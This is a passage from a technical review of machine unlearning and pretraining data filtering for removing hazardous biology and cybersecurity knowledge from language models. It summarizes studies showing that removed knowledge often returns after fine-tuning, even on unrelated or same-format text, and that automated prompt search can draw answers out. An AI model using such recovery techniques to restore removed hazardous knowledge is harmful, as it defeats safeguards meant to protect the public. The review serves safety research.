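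Li and colleagues trace the problem partly to the retain text, Wikipedia articles with little information that would help distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. They had also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but the method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because similar text tended to teach the model the removed knowledge again. A developer using this method therefore has to choose between protecting knowledge of the neighbouring subject and removing the target knowledge thoroughly.

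How much removing one subject harms a related one depends on the pair. Li and colleagues also removed whole academic subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing physics lowered the physics score to chance but the mathematics score by only about one point. Removing economics lowered econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing law lowered jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%, nearly as low as the law score itself. These are all exam subjects with plenty of training text, so the losses probably come from overlap between subjects and have little to do with rarity.

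This damage is avoidable, however. Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors, arranged so that neither revealed the other. They then tried to remove the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors. Both RMU and PINT reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance. RMU also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, even after extensive tuning, while PINT kept it at 97%.

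RMU's design explains the difference. If every token about a person produces the same activation, the later layers can't distinguish a question about her job from one about her degree. PINT allows the activations to differ as long as the answer can't be recovered from them. The model was small and had learned each fact by training on it many times, so the result may not apply to knowledge from pretraining. But it shows that fine-tuning can remove one arbitrary fact about a person and leave another in place.

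### Whether averages hide losses on rare facts

If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr-7B's 29.5-point drop in virology would lower the overall average by only

29.5 / 57 ≈ 0.5 points

The results include a separate score for virology but none for obscure harmless facts. MMLU's exam questions mostly concern well-documented knowledge, and the standard scores for WMDP, TOFU and MUSE don't separate facts by how often they appeared in pretraining. A method could therefore erase many rare facts in chemistry or local history without much effect on any of these scores.

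TOFU's retained authors come closest to a test of whether unlearning preserves rare facts, since the model has met them only in a small fine-tuning dataset. But most methods use questions about those same authors as their retain set, so the model is trained again on the facts being tested. In Shkabrii and colleagues' experiments, two methods scored higher in general than the original model for this reason. A real language model holds an enormous number of rare facts that are not in any retain set.

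In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran gradient ascent on TOFU without a retain loss, so the model did not rehearse the facts it was meant to keep. In one run, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.99 to 0.64 for invented authors who were not in the forget set. For real authors, whom the model knew from pretraining, it fell from 0.89 to 0.78. The relative drop was about three times as large for the obscure facts about invented authors.

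This fits the worry that rare facts are more fragile, but rarity isn't the only difference between the two groups. The retained invented authors also closely resembled the removed ones in style and format. A direct test would need harmless facts of known frequency that are all equally similar to the forget set. Merullo and colleagues' edit to OLMo harmed the rarest relations most, but it didn't target any particular subject.

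### Whether memorized examples are harder to remove

Feldman's theorem concerns examples with high memorization scores, and it would matter for unlearning if those were also the hardest to remove. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested this on image classifiers. From each of two sets of photographs, they chose the 3,000 images with the lowest memorization scores, the 3,000 with the highest, and 3,000 with scores near 0.5. They then tried to remove each group with several methods and compared the results with a model retrained without it:

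score = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the difference in accuracy between the edited model and the retrained one, on the forget set, the retain set or new images. A perfect match scores 1.

Most methods scored worst on the highly memorized images. The least memorized images were easy because even the unedited model nearly matches a retrained one on them. But methods that train the model to mislabel the forget set did best on highly memorized images, which a retrained model also gets wrong, and worst on the others, where they caused errors that retraining would not.

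"Harder" in this study means further from the retrained model, so the finding is about untraining. For someone who wants the model to lose a subject, the least memorized examples may instead be the hardest to remove. Several methods left accuracy on the least memorized images very high but substantially lowered it on the most memorized ones. This fits Krishnan and colleagues' result that language models retained frequent biographies better than rare ones.

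Zhao and colleagues also found that every method did worse when the model represented the forget and retain images in similar ways. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) applied both ideas to language models in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*. Computing memorization scores takes too much retraining at that scale, so they instead used each forget text's similarity to the retain set, having observed that more similar texts tended to be more memorized. Their method unlearns those texts more strongly and penalizes the model for forgetting more than a retrained model would.

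On TOFU, adding this to NPO with a retain loss raised forget quality, a measure of how closely the model matches the retrained one, from 0.09 to 0.79 without reducing general performance. The gain suggests that similarity is a useful guide to how much effort each text needs. It doesn't directly show that highly memorized text is harder to remove, because the method also changed the point at which forgetting stopped.

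### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

All these experiments assume that the forget set matches what the model has learned. In September 2026, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They took 20 of the fictitious authors in TOFU and sorted 15 facts about each into three groups of five. The model had learned the first two groups, of which the forget set included only the first. The model had not learned the third group.

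They ran gradient ascent for 60 steps, once with only the first group in the forget set and once with the third group added. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the correct answers.

| Facts tested | Before | Forget set of learned facts | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and listed | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
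| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model got somewhat worse at everything, but hardly more so on facts about an author that were omitted from the forget set than on facts about unrelated authors. Similarly, a forget set that covers half of a hazardous procedure might leave the other half in the model.

Adding never-learned facts did little to improve the intended removal and reduced the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. The damage looks smaller in the answers themselves, whose overlap with the correct text fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

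The 1 − p factor in gradient ascent helps explain this. A model gives a low probability to an answer it never learned, so the update is close to full strength from the first step, even though there is no stored fact for it to act on. NPO would probably not avoid the problem entirely, because its factor depends on how far the probability has fallen from its starting value, and so also begins at 1 for a fact the model never knew.

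Forget sets made from specialist literature are likely to contain many facts the model never learned. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B got about a third of the WMDP biology questions wrong, although the forget set consisted of the papers behind those questions. Rarity could therefore make removal more damaging indirectly, because the model will have learned less of the more obscure papers.

Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set by questioning the model repeatedly and keeping the facts that appear consistently in its answers. This seems workable for removing facts about a private individual. To remove dangerous knowledge this way, the developer would have to extract and write down the hazardous material, and would still miss anything the model stores but doesn't output when questioned.

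### What a low score can mean

High and low multiple-choice scores are both poor measures of knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, according to O'Brien and colleagues. They prepared a subset of questions that resists such shortcuts, and a version in which the model has to complete a statement.

A model with no knowledge of virology could therefore score well above 25% by using patterns in how people write exam questions. RMU's 40.9% in Wang and colleagues' test might reflect either remaining knowledge or this test-taking ability. A model never trained on the subject might score higher than CUT's 29.3% in 2024, which suggests that CUT also disrupted the model's ability to handle questions on the topic at all.

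Free-form answers support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues attacked the edited Yi-34B with an automated search for prompts that would make it answer, it produced gibberish after 2,500 steps of the search. The original model answered within 50. This is good evidence of resistance to prompting, although they tried only one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. But a model that had never learned the answers would respond differently. In Shkabrii and colleagues' TOFU experiments, a model retrained without one author's data answered a question about his parents' jobs fluently but wrongly, naming a doctor and a military officer instead of a florist and a game developer.

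A model that still stores the answer can also get a low score. In *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) divide methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or to suppress its effect on the output. They class gradient ascent and NPO as removal methods and RMU as suppression, because RMU redirects the activations and may leave the information in the weights. They add that methods designed for removal may also work by suppression in practice.

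Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the edited model's activations at each layer, using half of the WMDP questions, and it did only slightly better than chance on the other half. This rules out one easy way to read the answers from the activations, but the answers may still be in the weights. In the same study, fine-tuning on cybersecurity text brought the model's score on that subject back up.

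## Fine-tuning tests: does the removed knowledge come back?

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their edited model on cybersecurity text, its score on that subject went back up. The unlearning may have failed and left the knowledge in the weights. It could also have worked perfectly, and the fine-tuning text may have taught the model the subject from scratch.

Relearning is the return of removed knowledge after fine-tuning. Many tests of it can't show whether the knowledge was still in the model or fine-tuning taught it again. Some count the training steps or examples needed to bring the answers back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that such counts have no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the facts would need.

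### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger randomly split a collection of unrelated facts into two sets, T and V. They train a model to unlearn both sets, fine-tune it on T, and then ask it about V. Knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 doesn't help the model infer that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If fine-tuning on the first fact restores the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

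This kind of recovery is likely if unlearning has only given the model a general tendency to get a certain type of question wrong. Training it to answer some of those questions correctly then weakens the tendency for all of them.

The test approximates a strict standard of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact completely, the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

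I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained model's weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. High accuracy on V shows that the weights still reveal a good deal about the answers. Low accuracy suggests that they reveal little, but doesn't prove it.

Deeb and Roger used four collections of facts:

| Collection | Example | Where the model learned it |
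|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining |
| MMLU | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning |

To keep the facts independent, they sorted MMLU's subjects into ten broad categories, so that T and V came from different fields. They also cut the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.

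The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain statements, while the later fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions. Each run used 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The main results use unlearning strengths that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

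They report the outcome as a ratio:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning)

Across all three methods and all three collections learned in pretraining, the lowest recovery rate was 88%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returns because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model answers 64% of four-option questions correctly, a model that only guesses would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 56%, which restores about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had survived.

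Stronger unlearning badly damaged the model without removing the dates. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years facts strongly enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, fine-tuning on T still restored high accuracy on V.

### Checking the test itself

This test can falsely indicate recovery if the facts in T reveal something about V, or if fine-tuning just makes the model better at multiple-choice questions. Researchers can check for this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had not previously been trained on either set.

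Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birthdays. The never-trained model's highest accuracy across several settings was 31.2%. This is close to guessing, because the margin of error with about 300 test questions is around 5.5 points and picking the best setting tends to raise the score. The birthdays in T therefore reveal almost nothing about those in V.

The test could also miss knowledge that a model still has. To check for that, the researchers built a model that they knew contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on the others. The first half had not changed, so the information had to be there. Fine-tuning on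 T brought accuracy on V back to 83%.

This is a good sign that the test can find hidden facts, even when the model hides some people's birthdays and not others'. The test might still fail if a method hid every fact in a different part of the network. It also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming doesn't divide into pieces that reveal nothing about one another.

Deeb and Roger couldn't run the never-trained check on the Years, MMLU or WMDP questions, where it matters most, because no version of Llama 3 had learned everything except those facts. Some of the recovered accuracy may be educated guessing that such a model could also manage. Running the check on these questions would require models pretrained on data with those facts filtered out.

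### The facts that stayed removed

The invented birthdays gave a different result. Two simple methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, seem to have really removed them. The recovery rate after either method was below 35%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 34% if the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays. That is hardly better than the never-trained model's 31.2%. After RMU, most of the birthdays came back.

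This counts against the idea that memorized facts resist removal. A random birthday can only be memorized, because nothing else in the data predicts it. If facts that must be memorized were harder to remove, the birthdays should have been the hardest of the four collections to remove.

But the model also learned the birthdays differently from the other facts, through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger suspect makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Another possibility is that each birthday is stored separately in the weights, so training on one person's birthday doesn't revive another's. This second explanation fits less well, because the exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated and they did come back. One collection of facts can't settle which explanation is right. The result was also sensitive to small details. In an earlier version of the collection, a few names had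 accidentally received two different birthdays, and the removed information did return.

TOFU's fictitious authors appear only in a fine-tuning dataset, while dangerous knowledge would normally come from pretraining. If knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove, tests on TOFU will make unlearning look better than it is.

### Recovery from harmless text

Fine-tuning can bring back removed knowledge even when the training data is unrelated to it. Deeb and Roger's test included such cases, because its MMLU categories came from different fields. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), training on subjects like chemistry in that test undid the removal of business knowledge. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also lists fine-tuning on unrelated tasks among the known ways for unlearned knowledge to return. Someone who adapts an open-weight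 model to an ordinary job could therefore undo its unlearning without meaning to.

Yoon and colleagues questioned researchers' earlier view that the topic of the fine-tuning text matters most in bringing back removed knowledge. The BLUR benchmark had sorted fine-tuning texts by how closely they related to the removed material, and the closest texts brought back the most. But the sets differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured.

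Most of the advantage of related text disappeared when the comparison was repeated with equal numbers of steps, using the highest point of each run. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much of the model's original wording as text about the books did. This was measured by the overlap between the model's answers and those it gave before unlearning. Overlap can rise because a damaged model is writing normal sentences again, so this result alone doesn't prove that facts returned.

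Their main experiment used a stricter measure. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned TOFU's 200 authors, unlearned ten of them, and asked for those authors' full names. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name. Before asking, they fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of questions and answers:

- Other facts about the same authors, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"
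- The full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions, such as "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei, Taiwan…?"

Training on questions about different authors brought back far more than training on questions about the same authors, even though the first set contains nothing about the ten authors and the second contains their missing names, often with a birthplace that also appears in the test question. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, no amount of training on the same authors restored their names, but a few steps on questions of the same form did.

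Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, scaled so that identical sentences score 1. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 against the test questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors. In the unlearned model, the sentences that were similar in form also produced similar activations and pushed the weights in similar directions.

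Unlearning seems to have taught the model to fail at a certain type of sentence. Training it to complete other sentences of that type brought the names back. Nobody could guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the names must still have been in the weights.

These facts were also learned in fine-tuning, but they came back after gradient ascent, whereas the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's tests mostly stayed forgotten after a closely related method. So a fact learned in fine-tuning isn't always easy to remove. The strength of the unlearning and the wording of the forget set probably matter too.

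As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the forget set into many different sentence forms before unlearning. They report that this suppresses recovery of the removed knowledge when the model is fine-tuned on harmless text, speeds up forgetting, and reduces the loss of general performance. That would make sense if training can no longer lower the forget loss by changing only how the model responds to one kind of sentence.

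### Changes along the dominant directions

The geometry of a model's activations may explain this. At each layer, the activation for a token is a list of thousands of numbers that don't vary independently. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The leading directions are called the dominant components, and the rest are called minor components.

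Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied this technique to Llama 3.1 8B as it processed a forget set. The first few components accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent and the other unlearning losses they examined changed the activations mainly along those components. Fine-tuning on T then reversed the changes along the dominant components, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along the minor ones.

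For each component they calculated

recovery = (value after unlearning − value after fine-tuning) / (value after unlearning − original value)

If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some direction and fine-tuning moves it back to 9, the recovery is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or 88%.

A simplified mathematical model of training predicts the same pattern. After n steps of fine-tuning, the recovery along component k is roughly

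1 − exp(−c σₖ² n)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. Suppose one component has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 3% along the second.

The dominant components reflect what many sentences in the forget set share, such as their subject or form, while the minor ones reflect more of what distinguishes one example from another. If unlearning mostly alters what the examples share, then training on any examples with those features will undo it. This would explain why training on the facts in T restores those in V, and why training on sentences with the same form but a different topic can do so too.

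Dang and colleagues modified RMU by replacing its random direction with one associated with truthful answers, and by adding this direction to the model's original activation on forget text instead of overwriting the activation. Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, compared with 25.6% for a random direction, and the model gave more truthful answers on an unrelated test. They suggest that either kind of signal overwhelms the activations and obscures the model's access to what it knows. If so, the knowledge would still be in the weights.

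### Unlearning along the minor components

If changes to minor components last longer, an unlearning method should target those components. Xiao and colleagues do this by removing the average activation's direction and the leading components from each activation before calculating the forget loss. Shifting the activation along those directions then no longer lowers the loss, so training has to change the minor components. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU), and it can modify existing methods such as RMU.

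They combined it with two techniques from earlier work by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer to be unrelated to their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes the dominant components from each update to the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in tests of unlearning WMDP biology, using Deeb and Roger's split of the facts.

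| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after fine-tuning on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.0 | Not reported |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

With all three techniques, accuracy on the removed knowledge stayed near chance after fine-tuning, and MMLU fell by only 0.6 points. RMU lowered MMLU by almost 20 points, but much of the biology knowledge still came back.

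Most of the improvement came from CIR, which applies the same idea as MCU to the weight updates. Adding MCU to RMU or MLP Breaking alone lowered the final biology score by about one point. Adding it to CIR lowered the final score from 37.2% to 31.6% in cybersecurity and from 39.4% to 30.9% on the Years facts. The test sets are small because V was only a fifth of the facts, so a difference like the one between 29.7% and 26.4% could be due to chance.

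The best biology score may even be too low. Fine-tuning on some of the questions could train even a model without the knowledge to pick the longest answer, and so raise its score well above 26.4%, unless Xiao and colleagues' filtering of the questions made this shortcut less useful. As with CUT, such a low score may mean that the model can't handle the topic normally.

It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. According to the formula, recovery along the minor components is slow but possible. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the updates along these components tend to cancel out across examples, so even long training wouldn't reliably rebuild them. That argument depends on the same simplified model of training.

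The bigger uncertainty about quality is whether unlearning also removes rare facts that nobody meant to target. If the minor components encode what is specific to individual examples, they may also encode harmless details that resemble the forget set, and MMLU probably wouldn't detect the loss of those details.

### What other repairs withstand

Methods that do very well on ordinary benchmarks can still lose much of their effectiveness after fine-tuning. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) introduced a method that makes the model's predictions on forget text more uncertain until they reach a set level, and then stops. On TOFU, it reduced the success rate of two adversarial prompts to between 2% and 3%. But after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and general performance fell by 69% on average, while the score of PDU, a strong rival,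 fell by 61%.

These drops show how differently a model can behave when someone has access to its weights, but they don't show how much knowledge had survived, because the fine-tuning supplied the answers. Giving the same fine-tuning to TOFU's retrained comparison model would show how fast a model without that knowledge learns the answers. BLADE's design gives independent reason to think the facts survive. It freezes the original weights and puts all its changes in small added matrices, so switching those off restores the original model.

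Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, report a better outcome for DareU. They train a classifier to recognize whose data a response resembles, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that score low for the forget set. They say the method prevents rapid relearning when the model trains on the forget set again. However, their experiments remove facts and paper abstracts that the model learned in fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the method may not be usable for knowledge from pretraining, because it needs the original training data.

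Some repairs aim to prevent removed knowledge from returning by accident. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty during unlearning that is meant to keep the removal stable when the model later trains on something else. Including a single other task in the penalty was enough to protect against fine-tuning on several, such as mathematics and judging sentiment, and the method held up better than NPO and RMU. This helps when a developer adapts the model for ordinary purposes, but resisting someone who trains it on the removed subject is harder.

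Layered unlearning aims to stop fine-tuning on part of the forget set from restoring the rest. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) divide the forget set into parts and remove them in stages. With three parts, they first unlearn A while keeping B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. Each stage is meant to create a separate obstacle, so that fine-tuning on C undoes only the last one and the earlier ones still block A and B. They found that this made several unlearning methods more resistant to such relearning.

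By the same logic, fine-tuning on A would have to undo all three obstacles and could expose all the hidden facts. Deeb and Roger's test detects hidden facts because undoing one obstacle usually exposes all the facts behind it. A method that deliberately builds several obstacles can therefore score better on the test while the facts stay in the weights.

The result of a fine-tuning test also depends on how hard the testers try. Deeb and Roger examined a model protected by RepNoise, a technique designed to resist fine-tuning. After trying a wide range of training settings, they reached the same accuracy as with the unprotected model. Xiao and colleagues tested another proposal, sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss. They found that it helped in some cases but not in others, and that it often reduced general performance.

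### Distilling the model into a fresh network

A more drastic way to make unlearning last is to discard the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher).

As an ideal case, researchers trained a model that had learned some unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen any. Its outputs came to match the other model's, but a little fine-tuning quickly restored the unwanted ability. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same model gained the ability much more slowly when fine-tuned. The two trained models behaved alike before this fine-tuning, so comparing their outputs could not have shown which one still held the ability.

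In practice, there is no model without the dangerous knowledge to imitate, so the developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method and uses the result as the teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and knowledge that remains in the teacher but never appears in those outputs has no obvious way to reach the student. A version that uses less compute starts the student as a copy of the teacher with random noise added to its weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also takes more training to repair.

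At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much compute as training from scratch and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from small models and simple tasks, such as removing Korean while keeping English, or removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

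For a large model, 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch is a lot, and using it gives up most of the savings that made unlearning attractive. But developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, so the extra compute they need is mainly for unlearning the teacher first.

Distillation may lose rare facts. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on texts the developer chooses, so a fact that appeared once in the teacher's pretraining may never come up. Distilling on more text would pass on more rare facts but take more compute. The student would lose harmless rare facts in every subject, much as models do in private training, and the experiments with languages and arithmetic don't measure this loss.

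### Failed removal and the cost of removal

When knowledge returns after fine-tuning on unrelated facts, the method has failed to remove it. That failure doesn't show how much successful removal would harm the rest of the model.

The failure also doesn't seem to come from the need to memorize rare cases. The facts that returned in Deeb and Roger's tests included the dates of major events and the content of standard exam subjects, which the training data probably repeat many times. Two methods came closer to removing the random birthdays, which a model can only memorize, than any of the other facts.

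Relearning weakens some of the evidence that unlearning does little damage to a model's other abilities. In 2024, RMU seemed to do little damage because it lowered WMDP scores to near guessing with only a small loss on MMLU. But when Deeb and Roger tested the unlearned version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, fine-tuning on other facts recovered most of the accuracy that unlearning had taken away. The small loss on MMLU was therefore the damage from making the knowledge harder to reach. Measuring the damage from removing it requires methods that pass the fine-tuning tests, and so far researchers have checked those methods mostly on broad averages, which can hide the loss of rare facts.

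## Language models trained without the dangerous text

The most direct way to measure what a model loses without the text on a topic is to train two models, one on all the data and one with that text removed. The filtered model never learned the topic, so fine-tuning can't recover hidden knowledge of it, and no removal method has changed weights that other subjects also depend on. Any gap between the two models on a harmless subject shows what the missing text contributed to that subject. If good general performance depended on dangerous facts, the filtered model would do worse on subjects that developers want to keep.

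A filter that misses many relevant documents makes removal look less effective than it could be, and one that discards many harmless documents makes removal look more damaging to the model's other abilities. Researchers also usually replace the removed text with other text so that the filtered and unfiltered models train for equally long and use the same compute. The replacement text can make the filtered model slightly better at unrelated subjects, which may hide a small decline caused by the filtering.

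### Filtering biology from a model with 6.9 billion weights

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture with more instructional and specialist material. By the end of training, the unfiltered model got 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so it had learned some knowledge that filtering might prevent.

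Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. This simple word search cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain proxy knowledge. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples of hazardous-adjacent biology, ordinary biology and general text.

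Running both stages took less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model. In the main experiments, the researchers used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, and only for the milder of the two filtered versions of the model. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed every document the word search flagged, or 8.42% of documents. For the last 50 billion, they removed all the flagged documents (9.36%) for the strict version and 4.96% of documents for the milder one.

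They chose to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The word search alone is even less precise, so most of the 8.42% of text removed was probably harmless.

Despite this, O'Brien and colleagues found at most minor effects on general abilities. Their tests covered common sense, reading comprehension, exam questions in 53 subjects outside biology, and high-school and college biology. On proxy knowledge, the filtered models scored no better than chance at completing statements. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, though still worse than the unfiltered model.

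The test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. Damage is also most likely in these subjects, since virology scores fell far more than college biology scores in Li and colleagues' unlearning tests. The filtering result therefore shows that a model trained without much specialist text can still know general biology, but not that it still knows harmless virology.

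### Trying to teach the topic back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations for hazardous text. Earlier post-training safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

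Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' proxy scores. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from gaining it.

The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two AI chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They argue that good data would be harder to get than compute. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

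They also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' proxy scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document-level filter discards an entire article because of a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens related to the unwanted topic. They chose medicine as the topic to remove and biology as the related topic to keep, because models as small as theirs learn too little about weapons for a test to detect a loss.

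Two versions were tested, loss masking and token removal. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but gives the model no training signal for predicting them. Token removal also withholds that signal, and it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model can't read it either.

Both versions need a label for every token, so the researchers started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe, such as "references to health." They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. The label therefore covers the whole phrase "insert the catheter," not just "catheter." They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of these labelled tokens and used it to label the full training data.

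Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering, and both slowdowns grew with model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

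Such large ratios can correspond to fairly modest differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold difference in compute (about 3.8 tenfold steps) would make the filtered model's loss about 50% higher.

The models' answers to questions are easier to interpret. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. When the token-filtered models wrote free-form answers to health questions, they were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

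Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. In models with 521 million weights, it harmed biology performance less than document filtering that raised the medical loss by the same amount. More precise filtering can therefore reduce the harm to a neighbouring subject, though some remains.

### A smaller drop in Anthropic's experiment

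In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models with and without that information. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

They describe this fall of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

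(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was about a third smaller than the unfiltered model's. By the same measure, a fall in accuracy from 75% to about 58% would also be a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and some of that advantage may have come from patterns in the answer options, which filtering wouldn't remove.

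Scores for prose, code, general exam questions, and harmless chemistry and biology didn't fall significantly. The filter was probably much narrower than O'Brien and colleagues' word search, which could explain both the small benefit and the lack of damage. Much of the proxy knowledge in WMDP appears in ordinary scientific writing, which a narrow filter would keep. When Chen and colleagues made the filter stricter, performance fell mainly in harmless chemistry and biology.

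They also found that a classifier that does well in testing can do poorly in use. They had no labelled documents, so they tested six kinds of classifier on documents written by language models. The most accurate was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When they used it only to double-check what a cheaper classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions, probably because the test documents differed too much from real ones.

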